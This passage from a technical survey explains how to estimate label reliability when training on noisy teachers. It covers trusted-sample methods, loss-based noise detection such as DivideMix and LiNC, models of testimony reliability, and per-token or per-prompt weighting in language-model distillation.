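A trusted sample solves the problem with Cal and Dan. On 100 photographs with known labels, Ana would get about 90 right and Cal about 60, and the sampling error of three to five points is too small to hide the difference. But a single accuracy figure for each teacher doesn't show which of that teacher's labels to trust. Two methods use the trusted sample to estimate reliability for each input.

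Dehghani, Mehrjou and colleagues (2017), in *Fidelity-Weighted Learning*, start with a weak teacher that can label unlimited data cheaply. In their search-engine experiment, it is BM25, a formula that scores documents by how well their words match a query. Training has three stages:

1. The student trains on the weak teacher's labels, and in the process learns a useful internal representation of the inputs.
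2. A *Gaussian process* learns to predict the trusted labels from that representation. This is a statistical model that gives a variance with each prediction, and the variance grows with distance from the examples it has seen.
3. The student trains again, on the Gaussian process's predictions for all the data. Each update is multiplied by exp(−βΣ), where Σ is the variance and β is a setting.

With β = 1, a variance of 0.1 leaves 90% of the update and a variance of 3 leaves 5%.

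This weight depends only on the input, so it affects the result only because training is finite. Where the Gaussian process is uncertain, the student stays close to what it learned in the first stage, so the weight in effect determines which of two teachers the student follows.

The table compares the full method with simpler ones. The search scores are mean average precision, which is higher when relevant documents rank near the top, and the sentiment scores are F1 averaged over the classes. Both are multiplied by 100.

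| Training | Search (Robust04) | Search (ClueWeb) | Sentiment (SemEval-14) | Sentiment (SemEval-15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted labels only | 17.9 | 7.8 | 63.1 | 58.1 |
| Weak labels only | 27.0 | 13.0 | 67.2 | 56.1 |
| Weak labels, then trusted labels | 28.1 | 13.5 | 70.8 | 64.4 |
| Weak labels, then Gaussian process, no weights | 29.8 | 13.9 | 72.0 | 65.9 |
| Weak labels, then Gaussian process, weighted | 31.2 | 14.7 | 74.7 | 68.3 |

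The last two rows isolate the effect of the weights, which added between 0.9 and 2.7 points. The new labels added about as much as the weights in the search tests and less in the sentiment tests. For SemEval-15, the paper's table lists a score of 69.5 for a variant with a general-purpose representation, which is odd because the text calls the full method the best.

Dehghani and colleagues also tried sampling each example in proportion to its confidence instead of scaling its update. The student improved faster at first and then slowed down, because it kept training on examples close to the trusted ones.

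### Calibrating the teacher's own confidence

In *SLaM* ("student-label mixing", 2023), Kontonis, Iliopoulos and colleagues study a large teacher model that learns from a small labeled dataset and then labels a much larger one for a smaller student. SLaM assumes that the teacher's top label for input x is right with probability α(x), and that otherwise the true label is equally likely to be any of the teacher's other top k choices.

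Kontonis and colleagues estimate α(x) from the teacher's *margin*, the gap between its two highest probabilities. On a trusted sample that the teacher has not seen, usually 500 examples, they record the margin and whether the top label is correct. They then use isotonic regression to fit a step function that never falls as the margin rises. The teacher's confidence doesn't have to match its accuracy, as long as higher margins go with higher accuracy.

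SLaM then applies forward correction with a noise rate that varies with the input. If the student gives the teacher's top label a probability of p, the mixed prediction for that label is

α p + (1 − α)(1 − p)/(k − 1).

This equals π p + (1 − π)/k, with π = (kα − 1)/(k − 1). It is the reliability mixture with careless labels spread evenly over the teacher's top k choices. The gradient identity therefore applies when the teacher supplies a single label, so in that case SLaM trains the student with the reliability posterior w.

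For example, suppose k = 5 and the student gives the label a probability of 0.05. If the teacher's margin implies that α is 0.8, then π is 0.75 and the weight is 0.43. If α is 0.5, then π is 0.375 and the weight is 0.13, so the same disagreement reduces the weight proportionally more when the teacher is less confident.

The table gives the student's accuracy in percent. The teacher supplied full probability distributions in these tests, so the match with w is only approximate.

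| Dataset | Labeled data for the teacher | Teacher | Ordinary training on its labels | SLaM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 5,000 images | 36.0 | 37.9 | 42.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 17,500 images | 62.1 | 63.5 | 64.0 |
| ImageNet (1,000 kinds of object) | 5% of training set | 39.5 | 41.7 | 48.1 |
| ImageNet | 30% of training set | 67.9 | 69.1 | 69.1 |

The gain is large when the teacher is poor and disappears as the teacher improves. An earlier method by some of the same researchers, which reweights whole examples, scored 38.6% in the first row and 41.7% in the third, barely better than ordinary training. All the figures are somewhat inflated because each is the best test accuracy a method reached at any point in training.

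SLaM's main weakness is that α depends only on the margin. Suppose the teacher is confidently wrong about dark photographs, which make up 2% of the data. A sample of 500 contains about ten of them, and the step function averages these with hundreds of sharp photographs that have the same margin. The wrong labels on the dark photographs then get high weights.

### What each source costs and how it fails

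| Evidence | What it costs | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Several labels per item | Three or more annotators on the same items | Annotators share errors, or their skills vary with the type of item |
| One label per item, from many annotators | Many labels from each annotator, and repeated training | The student memorises the labels or learns an error that most annotators share |
| Trusted labels with a Gaussian process | Expert labels and a second model | Inputs differ from the trusted ones, so the weak teacher's errors remain |
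| Trusted labels with the teacher's margin | Hundreds to thousands of expert labels | The teacher is confidently wrong on a small group of inputs |

A trusted sample can be small when it is combined with labels from several teachers. Ibrahim and colleagues note that a few true labels reduce EM's errors in estimating the annotators' transition matrices. Hossain and colleagues used 100 trusted examples per dataset to choose between majority voting and more elaborate rules that allow for shared errors. On each of eight datasets of factual claims, the procedure chose majority voting.

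There may also be a limit to how many trusted labels a noisy judge can replace. Kohli reports that Dorner and colleagues proved in 2025 that when a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no statistical correction can reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half. Their result concerns measuring a model's performance rather than training a student, but the same expert labels often serve both purposes.

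## Estimating reliability from the student's own predictions

The student's own predictions can be used to estimate reliability without paying for extra annotators or trusted labels. The formula for w already uses these predictions, but they can help only if the student is more accurate than the labels it trains on, which is often the case early in training.

### Why correct labels have lower losses

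When a network trains on a mixture of correct and wrong labels, it tends to fit the correct ones first. A likely reason is that correct labels follow patterns that many images share, so an update that improves the prediction for one cat image usually improves it for others. A random wrong label fits no pattern, so the network has to memorise it separately.

In *Unsupervised Label Noise Modeling and Loss Correction*, Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) replaced 80% of the CIFAR-10 training labels with random ones, about a tenth of which were right by chance. Early in training, wrong labels had clearly higher losses than correct ones. With ordinary training, accuracy on new images reached 67.8%, then fell to 25.3% as the network memorised the wrong labels.

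Consistent errors have a pattern, so networks learn them sooner than random ones. In *DivideMix*, Li, Socher and Hoi (2020) tested 40% noise that changed labels to a similar class, such as "deer" to "horse". After ten passes through the data, the network was so confident that most examples had losses near zero, whether their labels were right or wrong. Li and colleagues had to penalise confident predictions during these first passes so that the losses would help distinguish right labels from wrong ones.

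### Turning losses into probabilities

Arazo and colleagues convert each loss into a probability that the label is correct:

1. Train the student on all the labels for a while with ordinary cross-entropy.
2. Compute the loss −log p_θ(ỹ | x) for every training example, and rescale the losses to run from 0 to 1.
3. Use EM to fit a mixture of two distributions to the losses, one for low losses and one for high losses.
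4. Take the probability that a loss came from the low-loss distribution as the probability that its label is correct.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 after every pass through the data.

For example, suppose half the losses follow a bell curve centred on 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the other half follow one centred on 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The probability that a label is correct is then 90% at a loss of 0.2, 45% at 0.3 and 4% at 0.4.

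This method uses the same evidence as w, since the loss is the negative logarithm of the student's probability for the label. But nobody has to specify π or u, because the losses determine how high a loss must be for a label to be suspect. The drawback is that the method applies one rule to every class. If the student performs poorly on all birds, correct "bird" labels have high losses and look like errors.

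The two papers use different distributions. Arazo and colleagues chose beta distributions, which can be lopsided, because the losses of correct labels cluster near zero. With 80% random labels, beta distributions separated correct from incorrect labels better than bell curves did. Li and colleagues found that beta distributions failed on consistent errors, and went back to bell curves.

### Mixing the student's prediction into the target

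*Training Deep Neural Networks on Noisy Labels with Bootstrapping* (Reed, Lee et al., 2014) trains the student on a weighted average of the given label and the student's current prediction. The "soft" version gives the student's whole predicted distribution a weight of 0.05, and the "hard" version gives only its top class a weight of 0.2. These weights are the same for every example, so a wrong label always keeps most of its influence.

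Arazo and colleagues replaced the fixed weight with the probability that the label is wrong, estimated from the loss mixture. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent.

| Training | 50% random labels, final | 80% random labels, best | 80% random labels, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 55.9 | 67.8 | 25.3 |
| Fixed weight, soft | 55.9 | 67.8 | 24.8 |
| Fixed weight, hard | 56.4 | 68.0 | 25.7 |
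| Weight for each example, soft | 57.0 | 67.8 | 27.8 |
| Weight for each example, hard | 65.0 | 71.7 | 64.2 |

The soft versions barely improve on ordinary training. If the code holds the student's prediction constant, a soft target only weights the label, which doesn't stop the student from memorising it. The hard version prevents this by pulling the student towards its own top class. For example, if 95% of the target is on "dog", memorising the label "cat" would increase the loss.

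That pull is harmful when the top class is wrong. The strongest version from Arazo and colleagues combined hard targets with mixup, which trains on blends of two images. With 80% random labels, it reached a final accuracy of 86.6%, against 46.7% for mixup alone. With 90% random labels, it ended at 9.9%, no better than guessing among ten classes. When most targets come from the student, it can easily make the loss small by predicting the same class for everything. Arazo and colleagues had added a penalty against such uniform predictions, but at 90% they also needed to introduce the student's predictions more gradually.

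DivideMix goes further by discarding any label whose probability of being correct is below a threshold, usually 0.5, and replacing it with the average of two networks' predictions. For the other images, the target is a mixture of the label and the network's prediction. DivideMix also sharpens its targets by squaring the probabilities and rescaling them, so 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.69 and 0.31. Each network's losses determine which labels the other network trains on, so that a network doesn't keep a wrong label just because it has memorised it.

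The table gives final accuracies from Li and colleagues, except for Clothing1M, where there is a single figure for each method.

| Data | Cross-entropy | DivideMix |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 80% random labels | 26.1 | 92.9 |
| CIFAR-10, 40% noise towards similar classes | 72.3 | 92.1 |
| CIFAR-100, 80% random labels | 8.8 | 59.6 |
| Clothing1M, natural errors | 69.2 | 74.8 |

These were large advances in 2020, and DivideMix is now a standard baseline. The improvement was much smaller on natural errors than on random ones. On Clothing1M, Arazo and colleagues scored a little over 71%. They suspected that their pre-trained network fitted the structured errors too quickly for them to be detected from the losses.

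### When the label and its replacement are both wrong

A single weight sets how much both the label and its replacement count. If the label has a weight of 0.2, the replacement automatically gets 0.8. But the replacement comes from a student trained on the same labels, so it may contain the same error.

Fan and Li (2026), in *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise*, measured this on CIFAR-100N, a dataset where human annotators mislabeled 40.2% of the images. Among the images whose labels seemed cleanest according to the loss, the replacement label matched the annotator's label on 99.7% but was correct on only 74.7%, and 19.2% of the replacements were wrong with high confidence.

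Their method, TRACE, scores the two sources separately. The score for the given label, s, combines three kinds of evidence:

- the probability from the loss mixture;
- how far the image's relations to similar images change between the network's early and late layers;
- whether two networks predict the same class.

The second of these relies on wrong labels affecting early layers less than later ones. With 50% random labels on CIFAR-10, Fan and Li compared each mislabeled image with the average image of its true class and of its wrong class. In the first group of layers, 29.0% of these images were closer to the wrong class, compared with 99.7% in the last group.

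The replacement's score, r, is its highest class probability. The label gets a weight of s and the replacement gets (1 − s)r. If s is 0.2, lowering r from 0.9 to 0.3 reduces the replacement's weight from 0.72 to 0.24 and the total weight from 0.92 to 0.44, so the image has about half as much influence on training. An image therefore counts for less when both its label and its replacement are doubtful, and the student doesn't have to fit either.

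Fan and Li added TRACE to four existing methods, including DivideMix. Average accuracy over ten kinds of artificial noise rose by 0.6 to 1.2 points, depending on the method. In a test on CIFAR-100 with 50% random labels, the complete system gained 1.5 points over its base method. Only about 0.2 points of this gain came from scoring the replacement separately, and the rest came partly from better scores for the given labels.

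The replacements improved more. Among mislabeled images that the loss had flagged as suspicious, 84.7% of the replacements were correct, up from 72.9%. On CIFAR-100N, though, the figure rose only from 59.7% to 60.4%. One probable reason is that r is the student's own confidence, and a student that has learned a common human error can be confident about it.

### A trust parameter for each example

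Moturu, Taati and Goldenberg (2026), in *LiNC*, make trust a trainable number. Each example i has its own parameter αᵢ, which starts at 1, and the target is αᵢ times the given label plus (1 − αᵢ) times the student's prediction, held constant. Training adjusts αᵢ along with the network. The derivative of the loss with respect to αᵢ is

−log p_θ(ỹ | x) − H,

where H is the entropy of the student's prediction, a measure of how uncertain it is. Gradient descent lowers αᵢ when this is positive, which happens when the label is more surprising than the student's uncertainty would lead one to expect.

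Suppose the student gives the four animals probabilities of 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05, so the entropy H is 0.59. A label with probability 0.05 has a loss of 3.0, which is above H, so its trust falls. The label with probability 0.85 has a loss of 0.16, which is below H, so its trust rises. If all four probabilities are a quarter, every label's loss equals H and trust doesn't change.

The rule is less suitable for ambiguous images. If the student gives "cat" 0.6 and "dog" 0.4, H is 0.67. A "dog" label has a loss of 0.92, which exceeds H, so trust in it falls even though 0.4 is a substantial probability. This matters for medical images, where two diagnoses may both be defensible. Moturu and colleagues acknowledge that α can reflect difficulty as well as error.

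After five passes through the data, LiNC fits three bell curves to the trust values and uses them to divide the examples into noisy, ambiguous and clean groups. For the noisy group only, it uses the student's prediction as a soft target for five passes, then replaces each label with the student's top class. The ambiguous group keeps its labels because a version with two groups changed too many correct labels.

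Moturu and colleagues tested LiNC on ten medical image datasets with 10% to 50% random label errors. On one dataset with 20% errors, they measured how often a wrong label got less trust than a correct one. LiNC's AUC was 0.984, compared with 0.913 for the best competing method. With 50% errors, average final accuracy rose from 58.8% to 80.2%.

Most of that gain came from preventing the late decline. If ordinary training had stopped at its best point on each dataset, its average would have been 81.9%, slightly above LiNC's final result. When each method is measured at its best point, LiNC's average gain across all noise levels is only 1.3 points. However, the best points were chosen using accuracy on the test images, and someone with only noisy labels wouldn't know when to stop.

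LiNC can also hurt accuracy when there is little noise, because it finds a "noisy" group even if the labels are clean. With 10% noise on PathMNIST, a set of tissue images, it lowered final accuracy from 95.4% to 91.5%. The tests used only random errors, which are the easiest kind for the method to detect.

### How weights reinforce the student's beliefs

Weights computed from the student's predictions affect its next predictions, and this feedback can remove correct information. Suppose the student can't tell apart a set of murky underwater photographs, of which 95% show fish and 5% show penguins. A careful annotator labels them all correctly. But the mixture model uses π = 0.7 and u = 1/4, which implies that 30% of the labels are careless.

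The student begins with the right probabilities, 0.95 for "fish" and 0.05 for "bird". The formula gives each "fish" label a weight of 0.90 and each "bird" label a weight of 0.32. Multiplying these weights by the labels' shares gives 0.854 for "fish" and 0.016 for "bird", so the refitted student gives "bird" a probability of only 0.018. In the next round, the weight of a "bird" label falls to 0.15 and the student's probability for "bird" falls to 0.008. All the "bird" labels are correct, but each round makes the formula treat them as more likely to be mistakes, and the student's probability for "bird" eventually approaches zero.

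The outcome depends on the assumed rate of careless labels. With these settings, the student loses any correct label that makes up less than about 9% of such a group. If the assumed rate were 10%, the cut-off would be below 3% and the student would keep "bird" at a probability of 0.025. A gate is stricter than a weight, and one with a threshold of 0.5 would discard every "bird" label in the first round. A method that fills in missing labels would then train the student to call the penguins fish.

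Consistent errors, however, get high weights, because the weight measures how well a label agrees with the rest of the training data. When an annotator labels every dog on a beach as a cat, the student soon gives "cat" a probability of 0.95 on these photographs, because sand and sea are easy to recognise. Each wrong label then gets a weight of 0.90. If a second annotator labels a few of the dogs correctly and the student gives "dog" a probability of 0.03, those labels get a weight of 0.22.

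Fan and Li's results for DivideMix illustrate the difference. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 74.2% with 50% random labels but only 52.3% with 40% pair noise, whose errors are consistent. In work on partial labels, Liu and colleagues likewise warn that choosing examples with small losses gives little guarantee that they are correct.

### Judging a witness by the testimony

Philosophers have studied the same problem in the context of testimony, where a listener may know nothing about a witness except what the witness says. In *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann model a witness who is either reliable, and reports the truth, or unreliable, and answers at random. Let h be the listener's prior belief in a claim, π the prior probability that the witness is reliable, and a the probability that a random answer would affirm the claim. If the witness affirms it, the probability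 that the witness is reliable becomes

πh / [πh + (1 − π)a].

This is the formula for w, with the listener's belief in place of the student's prediction and a in place of u. The listener's belief in the claim changes as well, to

h[π + (1 − π)a] / [πh + (1 − π)a].

Suppose π is 0.7, a is 0.5 and the listener gives a claim a probability of 0.2. When the witness affirms the claim, belief in it rises to 0.59, while trust in the witness falls from 0.7 to 0.48. If a second, independent witness affirms the same claim, belief rises to 0.89 and trust in each witness becomes 0.73. So an improbable report lowers trust in a witness only until independent evidence supports it. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch tested how people revise their trust in sources and found support for Bovens and Hartmann's model.

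The calculation works because the second witness is independent. In the murky photographs, however, the student learned its low probability for "bird" from the same labels that this probability helps to weight, so the probability adds no new information about whether the annotator was careful.

### What happens when everyone judges sources this way

Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2024), in *Knowledge through social networks*, simulated groups of people who judge sources by how plausible their statements are. Each group considers one claim. Everyone starts by giving it a probability of 0.5 and occasionally gets evidence from the world that is right 55%, 66% or 75% of the time. Once people are sure enough, they tell their neighbours in a social network that the claim is true or that it is false.

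One kind of simulated person updates their trust in each source, starting from an average of 0.66, while the other kind always assumes that sources are right 66% of the time. The first kind uses a model by the philosopher Erik Olsson, in which a source can be worse than chance, so a distrusted source's assertion may count as evidence for the opposite. Each person has a "shadow" who gets the same evidence from the world but never communicates, which isolates the effect of the network.

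Updating trust made surprisingly little difference to accuracy, but it increased polarisation. Hahn and colleagues counted a group as polarised if it contained both someone almost certain the claim was true and someone almost certain it was false. Groups of shadows with fixed trust never polarised, but some groups of shadows who updated their trust did. Communication also caused polarisation, even with fixed trust, because the same evidence reached people repeatedly through different neighbours and they treated each report as independent. The two effects reinforced each other, and larger networks polarised more.

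These simulated people all tried to be accurate and had no preferred conclusion, but misleading early evidence could still make later, correct evidence look unreliable. Something similar could happen to two students trained on the same noisy labels in different orders, although a network that learns from thousands of related images has more chances to correct its mistakes than a person considering a single claim.

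There is still a good case for this kind of updating. When someone asserts that the Earth is flat, the listener's other knowledge is evidence about how reliable the speaker is. The usual alternative is to compare a source's past reports with what turned out to be true, as a learner does with a trusted sample, but there may be no record to check for a one-off event such as a crime, or for a stranger's only report. Several philosophers have therefore regarded judging sources by the plausibility of their claims as the rational approach. Hahn and colleagues cite experiments, including those in Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, as evidence that people do judge sources this way. In their simulations, doing so can improve accuracy under some conditions.

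A listener may do about as well without estimating reliability. Hahn and colleagues note that even someone who misjudges the quality of evidence will approach the truth, as long as they know which way each piece points and the pieces are independent. Unweighted training on randomly flipped labels succeeds for much the same reason. Estimating reliability matters more when evidence is scarce or errors are related, but plausibility is a poor guide when the listener shares the source's errors. *How good is your evidence and how would you know?* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2018), an earlier study of single sources, identifies conditions in which no strategy for estimating quality helps. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) compares Olsson's model with Bovens and Hartmann's and concludes that important questions about how people should reason remain open.

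### Breaking the feedback

One safeguard is to train a second network, as DivideMix does. The two networks start from different random parameters and see the data in a different order, so they make somewhat different mistakes. Li and colleagues tested the benefit by training a single network that chose its own training labels. Comparing it with just one network from the full system excludes the benefit of averaging two predictions. In this comparison, training with a second network raised final accuracy from 92.2% to 92.4% on CIFAR-10 with 80% random labels, and from 27.2% to 29.2% on CIFAR-100 with 90%. The benefit is small, and the second network can't reveal errors that both networks learn from the same labels, such as classifying dogs on beaches as cats.

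Stopping early helps when the student learns the errors later than the correct labels. With 40% noise towards similar classes, ordinary training on CIFAR-10 peaked at 85.0% accuracy before falling to 72.3%, so stopping in time would have preserved most of the peak accuracy. Choosing when to stop usually requires some correctly labeled examples. Stopping early can't help with the beach photographs, because the student learns those errors as quickly as everything else. It may also reduce accuracy on rare classes, because the student often learns their correct labels late.

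The most direct safeguard is evidence that doesn't depend on the student, such as a trusted sample or a new annotator who makes different mistakes. Moturu and colleagues suggest that experts review the labels with the lowest trust. Checking only those labels finds isolated errors efficiently but misses consistent errors, because these have high weights. On CIFAR-100N, about a quarter of the labels that looked cleanest were wrong, so checking a random 100 of them would have found about 25 errors.

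## Weighting a language-model teacher by token or by prompt

When one language model teaches another, it supplies a target for every token, so a single long answer can contain thousands of targets. A trainer can also run checks by having the teacher attempt the problem or continue an answer from any point. These checks would be far too expensive with human annotators. Unlike the student's own predictions, they can provide evidence that doesn't come from the suspect targets.

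### On-policy distillation

The older way to train on a language-model teacher is to have it write answers for the student to imitate. The student then gets no practice in continuing from its own mistakes. On-policy distillation avoids this, because the student writes the answer and the teacher only supplies a target at each token. Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Proposing Better Rollouts for On-Policy Distillation*, name Qwen3.5, MiMo-V2 and DeepSeek-V4 as recent large models whose training included this method. The usual objective is to minimise

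E[ Σ_t KL(p_t ‖ q_t) ],

where p_t is the student's distribution for token t, q_t is the teacher's, and both depend on the prompt and the student's text so far. The average is over prompts and the student's own answers.

This is *reverse* KL, with the student's distribution first. Forward KL, with the teacher's first, mainly penalises a student for missing tokens the teacher considers likely. Reverse KL mainly penalises it for writing tokens the teacher considers unlikely. Many implementations estimate reverse KL from the one token y_t that the student actually wrote. As Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Verify Before You Distill*, explain, the training signal for that token is then proportional to

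log q_t(y_t) − log p_t(y_t).

A positive value makes the token more likely and a negative value less likely. Because distillation gives the student a signal for every token, it can reach the teacher's accuracy roughly ten times faster than reinforcement learning, which usually gives a single reward for the whole answer.

The signal doesn't depend on which token is right. Suppose the student is evenly split between a right token and a wrong one, and writes the right one. The signal is −0.22 if the teacher gives the wrong token a probability of 0.6, and −3.9 if the teacher gives it 0.99. The teacher's mistake therefore pushes the student away from the right token nearly 18 times as hard at 0.99 as at 0.6.

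The objective also gives every token a weight of 1. In the reliability-weighted loss derived earlier, the weight is the probability that the target is reliable in its context, so equal weights amount to assuming that the teacher is equally reliable everywhere, though not necessarily perfect. It would have to be as reliable on hard problems as on easy ones, and after a muddled paragraph as after a clear one.

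Chen and colleagues tested the last of these. At intervals during training, they had the teacher finish two partial answers to the same prompt, one begun by the student and one by the teacher, and had another model score the reasoning. By the end of training, on about 24% of prompts, the teacher's continuation of the student's text scored more than 0.1 lower than its continuation of its own. A teacher that can solve a problem may therefore give poor targets once the student has started it badly. The student learns from those targets and then writes the text for the next round, so bad habits such as repetition can persist.

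Their remedy changes the text instead of the weights. Answers are sampled from a blend of the two models, in which a token's probability is proportional to p_t^(1−η) q_t^η, with η between 0 and 1. Blending keeps the answers closer to text the teacher might have written. A separate network learns to imitate the blend, so generating text doesn't require running both models. With a 4-billion-parameter student, average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks rose from 28.5% to 35.4%, and answers became 41% shorter. With a smaller student, accuracy rose only from 16.1% to 17.5%. Weighting leaves the student's text unchanged, so it requires a way to identify where the teacher's targets are poor.

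### Why an uncertain teacher may still be right

The entropy of the teacher's target is the easiest indicator to compute, because the teacher has already produced the distribution. But an even split between two options has an entropy of 0.69 nats whether both options are right or only one is. A teacher solving x² − 5x + 6 = 0 might be evenly split between factorising and using the quadratic formula, which both lead to 2 and 3. Later it might be evenly split between writing a plus and a minus sign, where only one is right.

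Liu and colleagues show that the first kind of uncertainty doesn't harm the target. When the target is an average over several good routes, the student's average divergence from the separate routes equals its divergence from the averaged target plus a term that doesn't depend on the student. Matching the averaged target is therefore also the best way to match the routes on average, so reducing the target's weight discards useful training.

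Entropy weighting can't make this distinction. *I-SDPO* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) multiplies each token's loss by exp(−βH), where H is the teacher's entropy and β is 1, and rescales the weights to average 1. Before rescaling, both even splits get a weight of 0.5, while a teacher that is 99% sure of a wrong token gets 0.95. Zhang and colleagues warn that a confident teacher isn't necessarily correct. They didn't test the entropy weight separately, so their results don't show whether it helped.

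EOPD uses entropy differently. It adds forward KL where the teacher is uncertain, so that the student learns the teacher's whole range of options. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, it scored 0.6 and 0.9 points above plain distillation with the two students. But Liu and colleagues, who used a different kind of teacher, found that it scored 1.1 points below plain distillation.

### Forcing the teacher's alternatives

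Liu and colleagues devised a test to separate confusion from variety. Their teacher is again a copy of the student, this time with only the correct final answer added to its prompt. The test has five steps:

1. The model, Qwen3-4B, attempts 84 mathematics problems without the extra information. It got 62 right, and only those solutions went further.
2. The teacher reads each correct solution. The researchers choose up to five points per solution where its entropy is high and its second choice of token is a serious contender.
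3. At each point, they take the teacher's three most probable tokens and force each one in turn into the solution.
4. The model completes the solution six times from each forced token, again without seeing the answer.
5. A point is acceptable if at least two of the three tokens lead to the right answer in at least 75% of the completions. It is unreliable if all three do so in less than 40%. The researchers set aside the points in between.

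The student has to write the completions because a teacher that can see the answer would recover from almost any token, which would hide the failures.

The test found 271 acceptable points and 8 unreliable ones across 61 problems. The unreliable points were mostly near the beginning. After adjusting for differences between problems, position separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.83 (95% interval 0.66 to 0.95), so a random unreliable point came relatively earlier than a random acceptable one 83% of the time. Four measures of the teacher's uncertainty had AUCs between 0.51 and 0.57, where 0.50 is guessing.

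A likely explanation is that an early token can commit the student to an approach it can't complete, whereas near the end of a correct solution most of the steps are done and an odd token does little harm.

The test had only eight unreliable points, so a handful of problems could have produced much of the pattern. The comparison with entropy is also weaker than the headline figures suggest. The interval for one of the entropy measures runs from 0.50 to 0.84, which includes the figure for position. Every point in the test had high entropy, which removed much of the variation that could have made entropy a useful predictor. The test shows that entropy can't separate reliable from unreliable points within this group, but it doesn't show whether high-entropy points are less reliable than the rest.

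The restriction to correct solutions matters even more, because it means the student reached the right answer from the text before each point. Training also uses failed solutions, where the late points come after the mistake and the teacher has to continue from bad text. Chen and colleagues' measurements suggest that its targets may be poor there, so reliability could fall with position in failed solutions.

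### From position to a weight

Liu and colleagues turned the pattern into a weight that rises along the answer:

w(r) = 0.25 + 0.75 σ((r − 0.3)/0.1).

Here r is the token's position as a fraction of the answer's length, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) is the *sigmoid*, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The weight is 0.29 at the start, 0.63 three tenths of the way through, 0.91 halfway through and almost 1 at the end.

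The test supports the direction of this curve but not its values. About 97% of the classified points were acceptable. Even if three tenths of those points, including all eight failures, lay in the first three tenths of the answers, the teacher would have been reliable at 90% of these early points, far above a weight of 0.3. Including the points the researchers set aside would lower that figure. However, the test covered only points where the teacher was uncertain, while training applies the weight to every token, including the many early ones where the teacher is confident and may be right to be.

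The weight still produced small gains on three models. The table gives average accuracy in percent on four sets of competition-style mathematics problems.

| Model | Equal weights | Position weights | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 70.27 | 70.66 | 0.39 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 45.56 | 45.91 | 0.35 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.07 | 70.57 | 0.50 |

The same curve beat equal weights on models from three families with no adjustment, which is encouraging. Three other curves also beat equal weights on Qwen3-4B, and the gains from all four ranged from 0.30 to 0.65 points, so the exact shape made little difference. But Liu and colleagues trained each method only once per model. Their three repetitions varied only the random sampling of answers during testing, so they don't show how much the result would change with another training run. The gain on Qwen3-4B also varied by benchmark,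 from about one point on each of two AIME competitions to zero on MATH-500 and a loss of 0.6 points on HMMT.

A further experiment makes it harder to attribute the gain to the weights. Standard training pools all the tokens in a batch, so long answers count more than short ones. Liu and colleagues' position-weighted version also changed this, averaging within each answer first. They tested the two changes separately on AIME 2024, which has 30 problems.

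| Token weights | Tokens pooled across answers | Average taken within each answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 75.19 | 74.72 |
| By position | 74.54 | 76.20 |

Position weights without the new averaging scored lower than ordinary training. If late targets were simply more reliable, the weights should probably have helped in both columns. But differences of half a point are within this test's noise, so the test can't show whether each change helps only when combined with the other.

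Answer lengths also differed between the forced-continuation test and training. Solutions in the test could run to about 16,000 tokens, but training capped every answer at 1,024 and measured r within the shortened answer. In an answer that would have run to 8,000 tokens, token 1,024 is 13% of the way through. Shortening the answer raises that token's weight from the 0.36 the curve would give it to almost 1. However, training used a mode with less extended reasoning, so some answers may have fitted within the limit.

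A weight based on position is the same for every possible next token. As shown earlier, such a weight can't correct the relative probabilities the teacher assigns to those tokens and can only change how much each target influences the student's training.

### Testing the teacher on each prompt

A more direct way to test whether the teacher is reliable on a problem is to have it solve the problem. *Verify Before You Distill* does this in a method called teacher-gated on-policy distillation (TGOPD), using a *verifier*, a program that marks finished answers right or wrong. While the student generates its answers, the teacher makes three attempts at the same prompt. If at least two pass the verifier, the student trains on the teacher's targets at every token. Otherwise, the student trains without those targets, using reinforcement learning on the verifier's marks for the student's own answers.

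The reinforcement signal is an answer's reward minus the group's average reward. If one answer out of four is right, every token in it gets +0.75 and every token in the wrong answers gets −0.25. If all four are right or all are wrong, the signal is zero and the student learns nothing from that prompt.

The reason to spend computation on these attempts is that the teacher's confidence can be a poor guide to its reliability. The researchers collected ten teacher answers to each of 2,400 prompts per subject and tested how well the teacher's confidence identified the prompts it solved at least 70% of the time. The AUROC was 0.73 on mathematics but 0.51 on code, which is no better than guessing. Among prompts the teacher failed more than half the time, its most confident answer was wrong on 84% of the code prompts and 61% of the mathematics prompts. High error rates are expected here, because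 most of the teacher's answers to those prompts were wrong.

The teachers in the main experiments were copies of the student's starting model, each specialised by reinforcement learning in mathematics, code or following instructions. Averaged over seven benchmarks, a student with 4 billion parameters scored 56.67 with the gate and 54.57 without it. A student with 35 billion parameters scored 63.53 with the gate and 62.44 without it. The gate improved the average in all three subjects at both sizes. The improvement was clearest on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, where the larger student started at 60.0. It reached 60.2 with ungated distillation and 64.0 with the gate, compared with its teacher's 62.7.

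TrOPD, a rival method that treats tokens differently according to how far teacher and student agree, doesn't use a verifier to judge the teacher. It scored 56.51 with the smaller student and 62.66 with the larger one, which put it 0.16 and 0.87 points behind the gate. No repeated training runs were reported, so the gate's 0.16-point lead is too small to show that checking answers was worth the effort with the smaller student. The 0.87-point lead with the larger student is better evidence.

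### How often the gate is wrong

Three attempts give only a rough estimate of the teacher's ability. If the teacher solves a problem with probability p, it passes at least two of three attempts with probability 3p²(1 − p) + p³, or 3p² − 2p³. The table also gives the probability of passing at least three of five.

| True pass rate | Accepted at two of three | Accepted at three of five |
|---|---|---|
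| 0.1 | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| 0.3 | 21.6% | 16.3% |
| 0.5 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 0.7 | 78.4% | 83.7% |
| 0.9 | 97.2% | 99.1% |

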